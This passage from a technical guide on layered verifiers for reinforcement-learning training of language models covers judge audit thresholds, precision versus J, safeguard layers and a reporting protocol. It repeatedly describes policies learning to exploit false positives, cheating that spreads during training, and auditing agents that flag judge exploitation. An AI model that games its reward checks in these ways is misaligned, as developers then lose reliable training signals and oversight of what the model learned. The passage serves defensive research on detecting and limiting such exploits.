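If the developer can't identify the hard prompts in advance and keeps the judge on all rejections, the judge's rate of accepting wrong responses should never exceed the break-even rate of 7%. Removing the judge when its rate reaches 5% leaves room for error in the estimate and for an exploit that spreads between audits.

The developer can apply this rule by labelling a random 100 of the judge's new acceptances at each audit. At a 5% acceptance rate, the judge would newly accept 30 wrong answers for every 28 correct ones, so about 52% of new acceptances would be wrong. The developer would therefore remove the judge if at least 52 of the 100 are wrong. If the judge had reached break-even, one audit would have about a 96% chance of detecting it. A false alarm is very unlikely at the judge's current error rate.

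The limit of 52 applies only while 40% of rollouts are correct. When 80% are correct, fewer wrong answers reach the judge, and the same 5% rate corresponds to 15 wrong acceptances in 100. The developer should also recalculate the break-even rate after each repair to the checker.

Break-even is far too lenient a limit for the judge that reviews only the 14 prompts, because that judge could accept 42 of the 56 wrong answers before the pipeline's J fell below that of the checker alone. The developer should keep the 5% limit for this judge too.

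If a shared feature spreads among the judge's wrong acceptances, that is reason to remove the judge even if wrong acceptances are rare, since an exploit can do serious damage while J is still high. Training should then resume from a checkpoint saved before the feature spread.

### Precision first, or the highest J?

Gupta and Joshi list this question among the field's open disagreements. They credit Plesner and colleagues with the advice to put precision first, and Rad and colleagues with the advice to maximize J.

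The main reason to favor precision is that a policy can learn to produce false positives, while false negatives usually only withhold reward. Plesner and colleagues also trained policies with two language-model judges in place of unit tests. The policy scored 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge that often accepted wrong programs. But both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, so the larger one had both higher precision and higher J, and either rule would have chosen it.

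Precision alone is a poor target because a checker can reach 100% by accepting only the most obvious correct answers, which would leave the policy little to learn from. J counts both false positives and false negatives and, if the errors are random, determines whether the policy improves. But it gives an exploitable false positive the same weight as a harmless one. Rad and colleagues warn that false positives are especially dangerous at a given J, so the two positions differ less than they seem to.

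A stricter version of the judge shows what is at stake. Suppose it accepts 14 of the 56 correct rejections and 1 of the 597 wrong ones, instead of 28 and 13. J is then 0.888 instead of 0.903, and precision is 98.9% instead of 95.9%. The table compares each version with the checker alone, using the gap in advantage between correct and wrong rollouts in large groups:

| Share of rollouts that are correct | Strict judge | Original judge |
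|---|---|---|
| 5% | +1% | −13% |
| 40% | +3% | +3% |
| 80% | +7% | +13% |

Precision matters more on hard prompts and early in training, and recall matters more once the policy is usually right. At 40% the two versions are almost equally useful, but the strict one is the better choice because it gives the policy fewer mistakes to exploit. A developer can use J to rule out bad layers and then, among those that speed up learning about equally, choose the one with the fewest exploitable false positives.

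Another option is to change how training uses the verdicts. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats a verifier's rejections as reliable evidence of error but its acceptances as unlabelled. It found a substantial share of wrong answers among the acceptances of all three types of verifier it measured. This approach would suit the unit tests in the earlier example, where 96% of rejected programs are wrong but 17% of accepted programs are wrong too. It wouldn't suit the rule-based checker, whose acceptances are more reliable than its rejections.

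### Layers kept as insurance

A layer with no average benefit may still be worth keeping if it prevents a rare, severe failure. Suppose it adds 6% to the cost of each run. If a collapse wastes an entire run, the layer is worth keeping when it reduces the chance of collapse by more than 6 percentage points. If the developer would notice the collapse and restart from a checkpoint, losing only a fifth of a run, the reduction has to exceed 30 points. Good monitoring therefore weakens the case for keeping the layer. The case is strongest when the layer prevents failures that monitoring would miss, because a damaged policy could then reach users.

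An ordinary ablation can show that a layer prevents a failure only if the failure is common. Five collapses in ten runs without the layer and none in ten with it would be fairly strong evidence (p = 0.03). If only 5% of runs collapse without the layer, showing that it prevents collapse would take roughly 150 runs per arm.

The developer can deliberately provoke rarer failures. Both arms could start from a policy that already cheats occasionally, like the ones Khalifa and colleagues created by including a few examples of cheating in earlier training. The layer should stop the cheating from spreading in most runs, and the other layers alone should fail to stop it. The developer also needs evidence that the failure could happen in the real pipeline, such as past incidents or wrong acceptances found in step 3. Without a specific failure to test against, the developer could justify keeping any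 layer as "insurance".

The protection also has to act often enough. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the arithmetic experiments with faulty checkers, using a perfect grader on every tenth step meant that runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the policy still produced the trigger.

A layer can be worth keeping as a safeguard even if it doesn't contribute to the reward. A judge that only raises an alarm when the training reward looks suspicious gives the policy no incentive to fool it, and the developer can run it on a small sample. In the rubric experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues, a separate auditing agent flagged all six runs in which the policy exploited the judge's biases. But an alarm doesn't stop the exploit, so someone must be ready to pause the run.

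### What should a report on a layer include?

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for studies of verifiers. Their survey is a preprint from October 2026 by two independent researchers. They base each item on results from the studies they reviewed, but nobody has yet tested whether the protocol makes results more comparable. These items apply to a single layer:

| Subject | What to report |
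|---|---|
| The layer | Identity, version, answer-extraction settings, coverage, how finely it grades and its output limit |
| Its errors | False-positive and false-negative rates, or J and its uncertainty, measured on rollouts from both early and late in training |
| The kind of errors | Whether they are random or systematic, with separate tests for false positives and false negatives |
| Robustness | Results of adversarial probes if the layer is a model, and how often it returns an invalid response |
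| Training | The oracle reward beside the training reward, the final and best checkpoints, and the number of seeds or the variance |
| Evaluation | The grader used for evaluation, results for more than one model family, and breakdowns by problem and category |
| Release | The verdicts and the code |

The protocol treats the verifier as a single unit, so a report on one layer of a composite pipeline should also include the layer's error rates on the responses that reach it, results from training without the layer at equal cost, and the condition under which the developer would remove it.
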